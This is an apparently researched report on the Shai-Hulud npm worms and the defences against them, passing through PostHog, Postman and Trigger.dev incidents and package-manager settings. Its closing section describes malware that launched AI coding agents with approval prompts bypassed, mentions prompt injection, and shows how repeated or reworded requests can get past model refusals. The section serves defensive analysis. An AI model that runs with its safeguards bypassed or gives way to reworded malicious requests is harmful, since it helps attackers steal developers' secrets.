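These measures ended the outbreak, but attackers could still spread a worm with stolen npm credentials. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes how ChainDrop, a worm from August 2026, used them in the same way to infect every package that a maintainer could publish.

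### Where the first tokens came from

The attackers needed at least one working token or account to publish the first infected packages. GitHub says the worm entered npm through compromised maintainer accounts, but it does not explain how the attackers compromised them, so its statement is compatible with every theory.

One theory is that the worm started with phishing. Trend Micro states as fact that a fake npm security alert tricked a developer into giving up login details, but its account seems to merge two attacks. It describes packages with over 2.6 billion downloads a week and malware that diverted cryptocurrency payments. Those details match an attack on 8 September that Datadog Security Labs treats as a separate incident. In that attack, attackers phished a maintainer known as Qix and altered popular packages such as debug and chalk, neither of which is on Eriksen's list of the worm's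 victims. Unit 42 says only that the worm "may originate" from phishing, and it doesn't name a maintainer who was deceived. The worm appeared six days after the attack on Qix, which suggests a link, but little else supports this theory.

The evidence for tokens stolen through Nx is better. Wiz found several known victims of the Nx attack among the owners of the first infected packages, though it does not name them, so this overlap is hard to check. The overlap fits Wiz's earlier finding that many of the leaked npm tokens still worked in early September. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) goes further, saying that the attackers used npm tokens from the Nx leak. It also reports a suspicion that they used leaked GitHub tokens to obtain npm tokens and reused tokens from the worm's early victims. The blog is probably not independent of Wiz, because it gives the same count of 36 repositories and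 describes what "we" have validated.

Even if the tokens came from Nx victims, someone other than the Nx attackers could have used them. Eriksen attributes both attacks to one group because the methods were so similar, especially the posting of stolen secrets in public repositories. But another group could have read about those methods in the almost three weeks between the attacks, and could have copied the tokens from the Nx repositories before GitHub hid them.

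Pandya and colleagues say the worm differed from the Nx malware because it did not drain cryptocurrency wallets or disguise its code. The first difference is partly real, since the Nx malware did at least search for wallets. The second is doubtful, because the Nx script was also readable. Neither difference would rule out that a single group carried out both attacks and changed its aims.

The Nx leak is therefore the most likely source of at least some of the first tokens, but the attackers' identity is still unknown. They started the worm several times and could have used a token from a different source each time.

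## What changed in Shai-Hulud 2.0 in November 2025?

On 24 November 2025, ten weeks after the first outbreak, a rewritten Shai-Hulud infected roughly four times as many npm packages as the original. It still spread through stolen publishing tokens, but it ran earlier in the installation, could infect more packages with each token, and tried to delete the user's files if it found no usable credentials. It also posted some victims' secrets in other victims' GitHub accounts, which made it hard for companies to tell whether they had lost anything.

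### How the new version worked

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| When the worm started | After npm set up the package's files (postinstall) | Before (preinstall) |
| Program that ran the main code | Node.js | Bun |
| Packages infected per token | Up to 10, later 20 | Up to 100 |
| Where it posted stolen data | A repository called "Shai-Hulud" in the victim's account | A repository with a random name, sometimes in another victim's account |
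| If it found no usable credentials | No deletion reported | Tried to delete the user's files |

A preinstall script can run even if a later step of the installation fails. Unit 42 writes that the move to preinstall "dramatically widened" the worm's reach on developers' machines and build systems, but nobody has measured the difference. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) traces 99% of infections to the preinstall step, but this version of the worm used only that step, so the figure is not evidence for Unit 42's claim.

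Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, like the better-known Node.js. The preinstall script, setup_bun.js, downloaded Bun from its official site if the machine didn't already have it, then used it to run the main code in a second file, bun_environment.js. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) suggests that the attackers chose Bun to avoid security tools that watch Node.js.

The second file also introduced a new kind of failure. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, Eriksen describes infected packages that contained setup_bun.js but not bun_environment.js. The worm copied the second file by reading its own code, which sometimes didn't work. When someone installed a package without that file, setup_bun.js found nothing to start and quit. Eriksen thinks the mistake limited the damage.

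The higher limit of 100 packages mattered at PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites and apps. Eriksen's list includes about 60 PostHog packages, and one run of the worm could have infected only about a third of them under the old limit.

The attackers also tried to steal more from cloud accounts, using code that requested passwords and keys from the services where Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers store them. But Wiz found that the file meant for these secrets was always empty, and suspects a bug that made the whole step fail if any of the three providers returned an error. The worm still stole some cloud keys because it also searched files and environment variables.

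Finally, the worm could turn an infected machine into a GitHub runner, which would let the attackers send it commands through GitHub. To do this, it added a workflow that pasted the text of a GitHub discussion into a shell script, deliberately creating the same flaw that the attackers had found in Nx's title check. As of 25 November, Datadog Security Labs had seen no sign that anyone had used this method.

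### When the worm deleted files

The worm tried to delete everything in the user's home directory if it had no way to upload data and no way to spread. In the code that Datadog Security Labs published, this happened when the worm found no working GitHub token on the machine or in earlier victims' data, and no npm token. On macOS and Linux it overwrote the files before deleting them, and on Windows it overwrote the freed disk space afterwards, so recovery software would have had little to restore.

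Each time GitHub hid a repository or cancelled a token, the worm had fewer ways to upload data, but a copy on a machine without credentials became more likely to delete files. *The Shai-Hulud Attack*, from the newsletter Node.js Security, reports that researchers at GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, compared the mechanism to a "dead man's switch".

Neither Datadog Security Labs nor Wiz describes a victim who lost files this way. Their counts would probably not include such victims, though, because the worm left no repository on GitHub when it could not upload anything from a machine.

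In November 2025, cancelling a stolen token did not trigger deletion on the machine it came from, but in later versions it did. Akamai found that the worm of May 2026 left a background program running that deleted the home directory as soon as someone cancelled the token. Mishcon de Reya describes a similar "hostage token" in the Tensorlake attack of October 2026. Victims of these later versions need to disconnect the machine or remove the program before they cancel the token.

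### One victim's data in another victim's account

If the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it used one stolen from an earlier victim. Every repository it created had the description "Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming.", so it searched GitHub for that phrase, opened the stolen data and tried the tokens there until one worked. It then created a repository in the earlier victim's account and uploaded the new victim's secrets to it.

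In the Nx attack, developers could at least check their own accounts for a strange repository. In November, stolen data could end up in a stranger's account, so a company could have its passwords leaked even if it found nothing in its employees' accounts. Wiz points out that a company would have needed the entire collection of leaked data to be sure. A single account could also contain secrets from many unrelated organisations, so the accounts that held the repositories were a poor guide to who had lost data.

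The stolen data provided a way around this. Most of the repositories included the infected machine's environment variables, which Wiz used to work out what kind of machine it was and which package had infected it. Only 23% of the infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the others were on build machines running Linux, often for GitHub Actions. By contrast, most of the Nx malware's known victims were on Macs.

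### How large was the outbreak?

The published figures count packages, repositories, accounts and machines, and several of them grew within days.

| Source | Date of count | Packages | Repositories | GitHub accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Fortuna's blog | 24 November | 425 | – | – |
| Eriksen | From 24 November | 492 | 26,300 | – |
| Wiz, first report | Late November | – | Over 25,000 | About 350 |
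| Datadog Security Labs | 25 November | 796 | Over 14,000 | Over 500 |
| Wiz, *Aftermath* | About 1 December | – | Over 30,000 | Over 500 |

The package counts are the easiest to reconcile. Andrea Fortuna's blog took its figure from Aikido, Eriksen's employer, so 425 and 492 are probably counts from the same list at different times. Datadog Security Labs combined its own findings with other security companies' lists, removed duplicates, and counted 796 packages with 1,092 infected versions. September's total of over 500 is a count of versions, so the fair comparison is between November's 796 packages and September's roughly 200.

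Datadog Security Labs puts the packages' normal downloads at over 20 million a week, or about 87 million a month. Eriksen gives 132 million a month for fewer packages, and neither explains the difference. Both figures show how popular the packages were, not how many people installed an infected version.

The number of the worm's repositories depends on how researchers counted them. Datadog Security Labs used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which contains 13,686 of them for 24 November. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* explains that GH Archive generally captures about half of GitHub activity. Wiz also searched GitHub directly and found more than 25,000 of the repositories on the first day.

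Wiz's first report, *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack*, gives about 350 accounts for those 25,000 repositories, an average of about 70 each. The average is high partly because of the borrowed tokens and partly because build systems ran the worm repeatedly. An account with that many repositories would show up even in a record that misses half of them, which explains how Datadog Security Labs could find fewer repositories than Wiz but more accounts. Datadog probably also counted later, and Wiz's own figure for accounts soon rose above 500.

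Wiz had identified more than 12,000 affected machines by the end of December, and this count comes closest to the number of infections. Two packages, @postman/tunnel-agent and @asyncapi/specs, caused over 60% of the infections Wiz could trace, so most of the 796 packages caused very few.

### Why it lasted a month

The outbreak peaked on the morning of 24 November and fell sharply later that day, as npm and the affected projects removed infected packages. From 25 November to 24 December, the worm still created 100 to 200 repositories a day.

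Wiz traced over 90% of these late infections to a code editor extension from AsyncAPI, an open-source project whose npm packages were among the first infected. The attackers had published a malicious version of the extension, 1.0.1, on the Open VSX marketplace. The marketplace removed it on 26 November and went back to 1.0.0. Editors update only to a higher version number, so those that already had 1.0.1 kept it. On 24 December, a day after Wiz reported the problem, AsyncAPI released a clean version, 1.1.0. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days the worm was creating only a handful of repositories a day.

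Another 5% of the late infections came from companies' internal registries and from caches, which kept supplying infected packages after npm deleted them.

### What the leaked secrets were worth

Wiz found up to 400,000 different strings in the results of the worm's TruffleHog scans, which the attackers had not limited to verified secrets. About 10,000 of the strings (2.5%) were verified. More than half of those were short-lived login tokens, and only 25 of these tokens still worked on 1 December. News reports counted all 400,000 strings as stolen secrets.

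The remainder was still dangerous. Over 60% of the leaked npm tokens worked when Wiz published this study, a week after the outbreak began, and each could have started another one. Wiz checked again on 28 December:

| Kind of secret | Share cancelled | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud keys | About half | Hundreds |
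| Keys for AI services | Low | Over 200 |

npm's deadline for ending its old tokens fell between the two checks and may explain much of the improvement in npm tokens, though Wiz doesn't give a cause. GitHub and npm can cancel their own tokens in bulk. For most of the other keys, someone at the affected company had to notice the leak and act.

Secrets leaked by the worm probably led to a theft from users of Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. On 25 December, the company reported that a malicious update to its browser extension had cost users $7 million. Wiz had found two of the company's secrets in the data the worm leaked: a GitHub token with administrator rights and the credentials for publishing in Google's Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet later said with "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the worm.

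### PostHog and Postman, whose packages spread the worm

The attackers got into PostHog six days before the outbreak. According to *Posthog*, a summary of PostHog's post-mortem by the incident-alert software vendor ilert, someone opened a pull request from a throwaway account on 18 November and quickly closed it. The pull request altered a script that one of PostHog's pull_request_target workflows ran, and the script sent the attackers a GitHub token belonging to an automated account. Aikido identifies the workflow as one that assigned reviewers, and credits Adnan Khan, who had warned about Nx's workflow in August, with drawing wider attention to it.

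Unlike the Nx token, which expired when its job ended, this one kept working. The attackers waited five days, then used the token on the afternoon of 23 November to change a workflow so that it revealed all of PostHog's GitHub secrets, including the npm publish token. Infected PostHog packages appeared on npm at 04:11 UTC the next morning.

PostHog had removed the infected packages and cancelled the tokens by 09:30. ilert therefore gives the time to detection as 5 hours 19 minutes, but that is the time to removal, and PostHog must have learned of the attack somewhat earlier. At least one outsider, roskoalexey, also reported the packages to PostHog and npm, in *Malware in PostHog NPM packages*.

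The worm had at least one starting point besides PostHog. Eriksen detected infected AsyncAPI packages at 03:16, almost an hour before PostHog's. The worm can't have spread from those packages to PostHog, because the attackers already had PostHog's publish token by then. The attackers must have either compromised at least two organisations separately or started from another source that nobody has identified.

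Postman, which makes software for testing how programs communicate, was infected through AsyncAPI's packages. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the company's own account, describes an automated build that began at 05:00 UTC in a repository without a proper lock file. The build therefore installed the newest AsyncAPI packages, which were infected, on a machine that had a publish token. Eriksen saw the first infected Postman packages nine minutes later. Within 15 minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 packages, including the package that later caused the most infections.

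Chehab writes that the packages were available for about six hours, but in the same account's timeline, npm's staff removed the last infected versions at 15:56 UTC, almost eleven hours after the first release. Postman could not remove four of the packages itself because other public packages depended on them.

### Trigger.dev, entered through one installation

Trigger.dev makes tools for software developers. Its packages were never infected, but the worm reached the company through an engineer in Germany who was trying out a new project on 24 November. At about 20:27 UTC, the engineer installed the project's dependencies, one of which was infected. Trigger.dev never found out which one, because the installation finished normally and the engineer may have deleted the project afterwards. npm had removed most of the infected packages before the installation, but Datadog Security Labs had seen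 new ones as late as 18:00.

Just over two hours later, at 22:36, someone used the engineer's GitHub credentials to begin downloading the company's repositories. The audit log shows 669 downloads, many of them probably repeats, from addresses in the United States and India. The intruder was still active the next morning while the engineer reviewed colleagues' code, unaware of the theft.

Trigger.dev concluded that this was a single attacker because downloads from both countries overlapped, but the overlap fits two attackers just as well. The worm posted tokens in public, and anyone who found this one could have used it. Trigger.dev also assumes that the randomly named repositories in the engineer's account held its own stolen credentials. The repositories were empty when the company looked, and copies of the worm on other victims' machines could also have used the engineer's token to create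 them.

In the ten minutes from 15:27 on 25 November, the intruder overwrote 199 branches in 16 repositories and closed 42 pull requests. They signed the changes as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Researchers have not described any code in the worm that does this, so a person probably did it or ran a separate script. The staff noticed after about five minutes, when a Slack channel filled with notifications, and removed the engineer's account from the company's GitHub organisation four minutes later. The staff restored all the branches within seven hours, partly from copies on their own computers.

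| | PostHog | Postman | Trigger.dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theft of credentials | 18 November | 24 November, after 05:00 | 24 November, about 20:27 |
| First known misuse | 23 November, 15:28 | 24 November, 05:09 | 24 November, 22:36 |
| Discovery | 24 November, by 09:30 | 24 November, 08:05 | 25 November, about 15:32 |
| From theft to misuse | About 5 days | Under 10 minutes | About 2 hours |
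| From misuse to discovery | Up to 18 hours | About 3 hours | About 17 hours |

Trigger.dev discovered the intruder because of the vandalism. No alarm for mass downloads went off, if the company had one, so it might have taken much longer to notice an intruder who only copied code.

The worm could not spread through Trigger.dev because the engineer's laptop held no publish token and the company also required two-factor authentication for publishing. But a day after the discovery, the engineer found a private key for Trigger.dev's GitHub application in the laptop's trash folder. The application could change code in customers' repositories. To use the key, an attacker would also have needed each customer's identification number. The company kept these numbers in a database the intruder had not reached, but it acknowledges that someone with the key might have been able to get them from GitHub.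 Trigger.dev replaced the key almost 48 hours after the infection and found no sign of misuse, though it could not rule this out.

### Was the timing deliberate?

The attack came 15 days before 9 December, when npm planned to cancel its old type of publish token. Eriksen writes that the attacker "seized the moment" for one more attack before the deadline. All About Industries' *Shai Hulud 2 New Worm Variant Compromises Thousands of NPM Packages* (2025) goes further and says the timing was no coincidence. Both rely on the dates alone and cite no message from the attackers or anything in the code that refers to the deadline.

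The motive is plausible because npm had announced the date in advance, and anyone holding old tokens had a reason to use them before then. But the deadline can't explain much of what the attackers did. They entered PostHog through a workflow flaw, and they collected GitHub tokens and cloud keys that npm's deadline would not affect. They also had PostHog's GitHub token for five days before using it to get the publish token, which doesn't suggest they were in a great hurry.

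GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) gives a different explanation, that an organised group studied the community's defences and quickly adapted. It does not mention the deadline. It cites a "shortened timeline between variants", which is hard to reconcile with the dates of the main attacks. The first worm came less than three weeks after the Nx attack, and the second came ten weeks after that.

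## Could network filters or install settings have stopped the theft?

Turning off install scripts would have stopped almost all the infections in the three attacks of 2025. An ordinary network allowlist would have helped much less, because the malware sent most of the stolen data to GitHub, which developers need to access.

### Why the attackers used GitHub

GitHub is a convenient place for attackers to send stolen data. Developers' machines and build servers connect to it all day, so one more upload doesn't stand out. The connection is encrypted, so a firewall can normally identify the site a machine contacts but not what it sends. The malware logs in with the victim's own token, so the upload looks like the victim's work. The attackers also don't need their own server, which investigators could trace or shut down.

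Wiz believes the Nx attackers first used webhook.site to receive Nx's publish token. The service gives users a web address and shows them whatever is sent there, but limits anonymous users to 100 records. That was enough for one token but far too few for the victims of a popular package, so Wiz thinks the attackers switched to the victims' GitHub accounts. The attackers could have set up many webhook.site addresses instead, so the limit may not fully explain the switch.

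Because the attackers put the stolen data in public GitHub repositories, anyone could read it, and GitHub could find and hide the repositories. A private server would have avoided these problems for them, but an allowlist would have blocked connections to it.

### What an allowlist cannot distinguish

Suppose a company lets its build machines connect only to npm and GitHub. A build downloads source code from github.com and may look up releases through GitHub's API at api.github.com. The Nx malware created its repository and uploaded its file through the same API. The build's requests and the malware's requests both reach the firewall as encrypted connections to a permitted address.

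The company could remove api.github.com from the list. That would have stopped the Nx upload, but it would also block much of what the GitHub command-line program does. Malware could still push data to an existing repository through github.com, because a rule that lets git, the program developers use to transfer code, download from that address also lets it upload.

npm has the same weakness. Its command-line program installs and publishes packages through one address, so a machine that could install an infected package could also publish the worm's next copies.

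An allowlist would still have helped at a few points. The November worm downloaded Bun from its official site if the machine didn't already have it, so an allowlist that happened to omit that site would have stopped the worm on those machines. An allowlist on GitHub's runners could have blocked the September worm's uploads to webhook.site, but the worm also wrote the secrets to GitHub's logs.

GitHub is building such a filter for its runners. According to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, the "Actions network firewall" is in technical preview and only records outgoing traffic, but a later version should be able to block traffic too. The record could reveal a connection to an unfamiliar site, but an upload to GitHub would be much harder to spot.

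### Separating reading from writing

A company can filter more precisely if it sends all traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each request before passing it on. This requires installing the company's own certificate on every machine. The proxy could allow downloads from GitHub but block requests to create repositories or push code outside the company's organisation.

The rules for such a proxy are tricky to write. Blocking POST requests, which normally send data, would break ordinary downloads because git also uses POST to fetch code. The proxy has to check which git service each request is for. GitHub's GraphQL API uses the same address for reads and writes, so the proxy has to examine the contents of each request to it. Git can also connect through SSH, which a web proxy can't decrypt, so the company would have to block or restrict SSH as well.

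Even a well-configured proxy has to let developers push to the company's own repositories. The September worm used this kind of access to add workflows, which ran on GitHub's machines, where the proxy couldn't filter their traffic. Analyses of the three attacks don't describe a victim with such a proxy, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would have worked.

Separating the two is easier for npm. A company can run an internal registry that fetches packages from npm, and block direct connections to npm from every machine except the one that publishes. The worm could still infect a developer's machine, but it couldn't publish from there. However, an internal registry may keep infected packages after npm deletes them, as some did in November.

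### Read-only tokens and isolated installation

A read-only GitHub token would have stopped the upload in the Nx attack, because the malware could not have created a repository with it. Build machines that only test code can often use such a token, but most developers need write access to push their work. Read-only GitHub tokens would not have stopped either worm from spreading, because both spread using npm tokens.

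Users without a GitHub token were not fully protected in November, because the worm could use an earlier victim's token. Removing the credentials or blocking the network could also make the worm try to delete the user's files, so it is safer to install packages in an environment that contains nothing valuable.

A container can provide such a place. It is an isolated environment in which programs see only the files they are given. An isolated installation could work like this:

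1. Download the packages into the container with install scripts turned off and access only to the registry.
2. Disconnect the container from the network.
3. Run the install scripts the project needs, without tokens or access to the developer's home directory.
4. Copy the finished packages to the project.

If a malicious install script ran without access to credentials or the network, it would find little to steal and have no way to send it out. Package managers' offline settings do not provide this isolation by themselves. Yarn's documentation says that its network switch prevents Yarn itself from making requests, but a script that Yarn starts is a separate program and can still connect.

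Isolation has drawbacks. Some packages download a browser or another large program during installation, and that download fails without a network. A project with private packages needs a token for the first step. The protection also ends when the developer runs the installed code outside the container, because malware hidden in ordinary code can start then. Sandboxes for AI coding agents also rely on isolation.

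Build systems can get much of the benefit by installing and testing packages in one job, publishing or deploying in another, and giving secrets only to the second job. This matters because most of the November infections that Wiz could classify were not on developers' own machines.

### What audit logs can show

Wiz advised companies to search GitHub's audit log for newly created repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names. This search helps only after someone has published the name the attackers used. A company that rarely creates public repositories could instead set an alert for every new one, whatever its name.

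Neither method covers uploads to an employee's personal account, as in the Nx attack, or to a stranger's, as in November. An alert also arrives after the upload, when others may already have copied the data. It mainly helps the company start cancelling credentials before anyone uses them.

Combining logs can reveal more of an attack, but the benefit is limited. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks modelled on real cases, including two involving npm, and checked which steps were visible in each of 11 types of monitoring data. The best single source showed fewer than 40% of the steps. Two complementary sources showed about 1.6 times as many, and the choice of sources mattered more than the number. In the Nx attack, for example, GitHub's log could show a new repository but not the install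 script that stole the token, while a laptop's log could show the script but not what intruders later did with the token.

### Turning off install scripts

All three attacks used install scripts to start their malware, and npm users could already disable these scripts in 2025 with the ignore-scripts setting. Most other npm malware also starts during installation. Of 16,223 malicious packages whose trigger researchers had labelled, 15,583 (96%) started this way, according to Tan and colleagues. This counts each package once, however many people installed it.

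pnpm, an alternative to the npm command-line program, has blocked dependencies' scripts by default since version 10, which Robert dates to January 2025. But a developer who used pnpm could still be infected by the Nx malware through Nx Console, because the extension ran npx, which comes with npm.

The main cost is that some packages stop working. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, lists packages that need approval in npm 12:

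- packages that compile code for the user's machine, such as sharp (image processing) and bcrypt (password hashing);
- packages that download large programs, such as Cypress, Playwright, Puppeteer and Electron.

npm 12 skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. A package that needed compiling may therefore fail only later, when the program tries to load it. A stricter setting makes the installation fail instead, which is more useful on a build server, where nobody may read the warning.

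An approved package can later turn malicious. According to npm's documentation, an approval covers only one version by default. pnpm and Bun usually approve packages by name, so an approval also covers an attacker's next release. npm's method is safer, but users must decide again after every update and may stop looking closely. Gooding notes that npm shows the command a script will run but not what the script does, such as reading environment variables or connecting to the internet.

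Blocking install scripts has not always stopped all code from running during installation. A package can list a dependency that npm fetches with git instead of from the registry. According to GitHub, the settings file in such a dependency could make npm run a different program in place of git, even with scripts turned off. npm 12 therefore also refuses git dependencies unless the user allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

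The larger gap is that blocking install scripts doesn't stop malware that runs after installation. In the September 2025 attack on debug and chalk, the malicious code ran in the browsers of people who visited websites built with those packages. Datadog Security Labs reports more than 2.5 million downloads but only about $500 stolen. Attackers could also put credential-stealing code in a package's ordinary code, where it would run as soon as a developer started the program or its tests. Blocking install scripts would then only delay the theft, except on machines that install the package but never use it.

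### Lock files

A lock file would have protected many existing projects, especially if the build could not change the file. Yarn enforces this by default on build servers, and npm does so through a separate command, npm ci. npm creates a lock file by default, but not every project keeps a proper one, as Postman's infection in November showed.

If someone updates the lock file or adds a dependency during an attack, the file can record the malicious version, and colleagues can then install it until npm removes the package. Lock files also block security fixes until someone accepts them. They don't cover packages installed outside the project, as happened in the Nx Console infections.

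### Waiting before accepting new versions

A waiting period keeps a project from installing a release until it reaches a certain age, by which time npm may have removed a malicious one. When pnpm introduced its setting, it said that malicious versions usually disappear from the registry within an hour. The attacks described here often took longer:

| Packages | Time until npm removed them |
|---|---|
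| Main nx package | About four hours |
| @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud | Nearly 12 hours |
| September worm's packages | Not published; new releases appeared for about 41 hours |
| PostHog, November | At most 5 hours 19 minutes |
| Postman, November | Almost 11 hours for the last versions |

Waiting one day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid the compromised Nx, PostHog and Postman packages. It might not have been enough for the September worm, but we can't be sure because nobody has published when npm removed each package. A three-day delay would at least have lasted longer than the outbreak.

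Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, recommends a waiting period of eight days, based on how long it took to detect malware listed in GitHub's advisory database. Tassio found that this gives significant protection with little or no harm to developers. The database includes only malware that someone found, so it can't show how long undetected malware survives.

Waiting to install new versions can break builds and delay urgent fixes. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed because the version of caniuse-lite, an indirect dependency, was less than five hours old. That package has a new version almost every day. If npm's waiting period blocks a security fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before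 proposing an ordinary new version, but it proposes security updates immediately.

Users can exempt chosen packages from the wait, and npm's documentation suggests doing this for a company's own packages. This is convenient, but a worm like Shai-Hulud makes it risky, because a company's own packages could be the first to endanger its staff.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Hacker News users debated whether a waiting period would help detection much. One worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will notice the malware in time. Automated scanners reduce this problem because they can examine a release before anyone installs it. Socket's scanner flagged the Nx packages soon after their release. But users gave the first public warnings about both Nx and @ctrl/tinycolor, so some detection depended on people who installed new versions early.

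### The defaults in late 2026

The four main package managers now block most install scripts by default, but they differ on waiting periods.

| Program | Install scripts of dependencies | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Off unless approved | None unless the user sets one |
| pnpm 11 | Off unless approved | 1 day |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | Off unless enabled | 3 days, or 1 day in some accounts |
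| Bun | Off, except for a built-in list of trusted packages | Available as a setting |

npm has offered a waiting period since February 2026, as Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reported, but users have to turn it on. pnpm's one-day default arrived with version 11, according to Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*. Kochan is the project's lead maintainer.

Sources disagree about Yarn's defaults. Yarn's documentation gives a minimum release age of three days, while Mansharof (2026), in *ARTIFACTORY*, gives one day. The documentation also says that Yarn blocks install scripts by default, while *install script allowlists* (2026), on Nesbitt's blog, describes the block as something the user sets. The accounts may refer to different versions. University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely* recommends setting both explicitly, so that developers don't rely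 on the defaults.

Bun's *Add a trusted dependency* explains that its built-in list covers popular packages whose scripts Bun considers safe, but only if the packages come from npm. A project's own list replaces the built-in one, and an empty list blocks every dependency's scripts. The evidence about Bun's waiting period is weaker. Hacker News user postalcoder gives instructions for setting one, which suggests that it isn't on by default.

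### The measures against the three attacks

The table assumes that victims already had the measure in place and that the attackers did not adapt to it. "Stopped" means the malware could not have stolen secrets from the machine, "limited" means the measure would have blocked only part of the attack, and "missed" means it would have made little difference.

| Measure | Nx, August | Shai-Hulud, September | Shai-Hulud 2.0, November |
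|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist that includes GitHub and npm | Missed: the upload went to GitHub | Limited: blocked webhook.site, but not GitHub or npm | Limited: blocked the download of Bun where it was missing |
| Proxy that blocks new repositories and outside pushes | Stopped: the malware had no other way to upload | Limited: the worm could still add workflows and publish to npm | Limited: blocked uploads, but not publishing to npm |
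| Read-only GitHub token | Stopped: the malware could not create a repository | Limited: the worm could still spread with an npm token | Limited: the worm could still spread with an npm token |
| Install scripts off | Stopped, unless the user had approved the package by name | Stopped, with the same exception | Limited: stopped the npm packages, but not the infected editor extension |
| Strict use of a lock file | Limited: did not cover Nx Console | Limited: no protection during updates | Limited: no protection during updates or from the extension |
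| Three-day wait | Stopped: npm removed the packages within 12 hours | Probably stopped: the outbreak lasted under two days | Limited: did not cover the extension |
| Installation without credentials or network | Stopped: nothing to steal and no way out | Stopped, for the same reasons | Limited: stopped the npm packages, but not the extension |
| Alerts from the organisation's audit log | Limited: missed personal accounts, but could show private code becoming public | Limited: could show changes in the company's repositories, but only afterwards | Limited: missed data in strangers' accounts |

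## What do the attacks show about the permissions of AI coding agents?

People often call an AI coding tool an agent if it can run commands as well as answer questions. The Nx malware switched off such agents' approval prompts by adding one option to the command that started them. Approval prompts can therefore protect a developer from an agent's mistakes, but not from other software running under the same account. Stricter agents alone would not have prevented most of the Nx theft, because the malware could read the same files without an agent.

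### What an approval prompt can do

Claude Code enforces its permission rules in ordinary code, outside the model. Anthropic explains that instructions to the model can change what it tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. A model that misunderstands a task therefore can't simply skip the approval prompt.

However, whoever starts the agent can choose a mode without permission prompts. Gemini CLI's YOLO mode can be turned on only with a command-line option, according to Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*. Claude Code also lets users turn on its bypass mode in their own settings, but a project's settings file can't turn it on (Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*). In both tools, this helps protect people who download a malicious project, because its settings can't switch the prompts off. But an install script is a running program, so it can start the agent with any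 option.

On an ordinary laptop, the operating system separates one user's files from another's much more strictly than it separates programs that the same user runs, whether or not those programs are AI tools.

The Nx figures show that even if every agent had refused to run without approval, the attackers would still have stolen nearly all the valid secrets, including the GitHub tokens.

An agent could be more useful to attackers if it had access that their malware lacked. For example, some developers connect agents to company databases or ticket systems. Malware could often steal the logins for those connections, but it would need code to use each service, while the agent can already use them. The known Nx requests were only for lists of files, so the attack provides little evidence about this risk.

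Approval prompts matter much more against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. Those instructions can't open files or choose start-up options on their own, so they do no harm unless the agent follows them, and an approval prompt lets the user refuse the resulting action. Anthropic warns that bypass mode, which skips these prompts, "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". For most developers, prompt injection is a better reason to avoid the mode than the Nx attack, in which the malware itself turned the mode on.

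### Which barriers could an attacker count on passing?

Several barriers stopped AI searches in the Nx attack even though the malware had turned off the permission prompts. Wiz reported the effects listed in the table.

| Barrier | Effect in the Nx attack | Could an attacker count on passing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Stopped almost a quarter of Claude requests and a smaller share of Gemini's | No, but the attacker can reword the request or try again |
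| Folder limits | Stopped almost a quarter of Gemini runs | Usually, because whoever starts the tool also chooses its folder |
| First-time acceptance of bypass mode | Stopped some Claude Code runs | Yes, in Claude Code as of September 2026 |
| Missing login or credit, or faulty settings | Stopped some runs | No, but these failures depend on luck |

The acceptance step is the clearest example of a barrier meant for people. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session in bypass mode, and exits if the user declines. But Anthropic says no warning appears in non-interactive runs, in which a program supplies the request and collects the answer. The Nx malware ran Claude Code this way. Some of the malware's runs in 2025 still stopped at the acceptance step, so Claude Code may have behaved differently then.

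A better-prepared attacker could have avoided the folder limits by starting the tools somewhere other than Nx's own folder. A folder limit is still useful when the developer starts the agent, because the attacker then cannot choose where it runs.

A missing login protects only machines whose owners can't use the agent either. The attackers could have supplied their own account, but they would have had to pay for the searches, and the AI company would have had a record of the account.

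### How much is a refusal worth?

Refusal is the only one of these barriers that depends on what the attacker asks for, and it is hard to predict.

A simple formula shows how this helps an attacker who can try again. If a model refuses a request with probability r, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

**1 − rⁿ**

If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 25% refusal rate would succeed 75% of the time with one attempt and at least once in two attempts about 94% of the time. At a 90% refusal rate, ten attempts would still give the attacker a 65% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, and rewording a request can work better than repeating it, as it did with Claude in McCarty's tests.

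The Nx attackers gained little from this because their script prompted each tool only once. Refusals therefore reduced the total theft, but no victim could have relied on one.

Refusing every request like the last ones in the Nx attack would stop some thieves but also get in the way of developers' ordinary work. Those requests were for a list of configuration files, which a developer might want for good reasons. They were suspicious because they came from an install script, which could not be identified from the wording alone.

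### When the agent installs the malware

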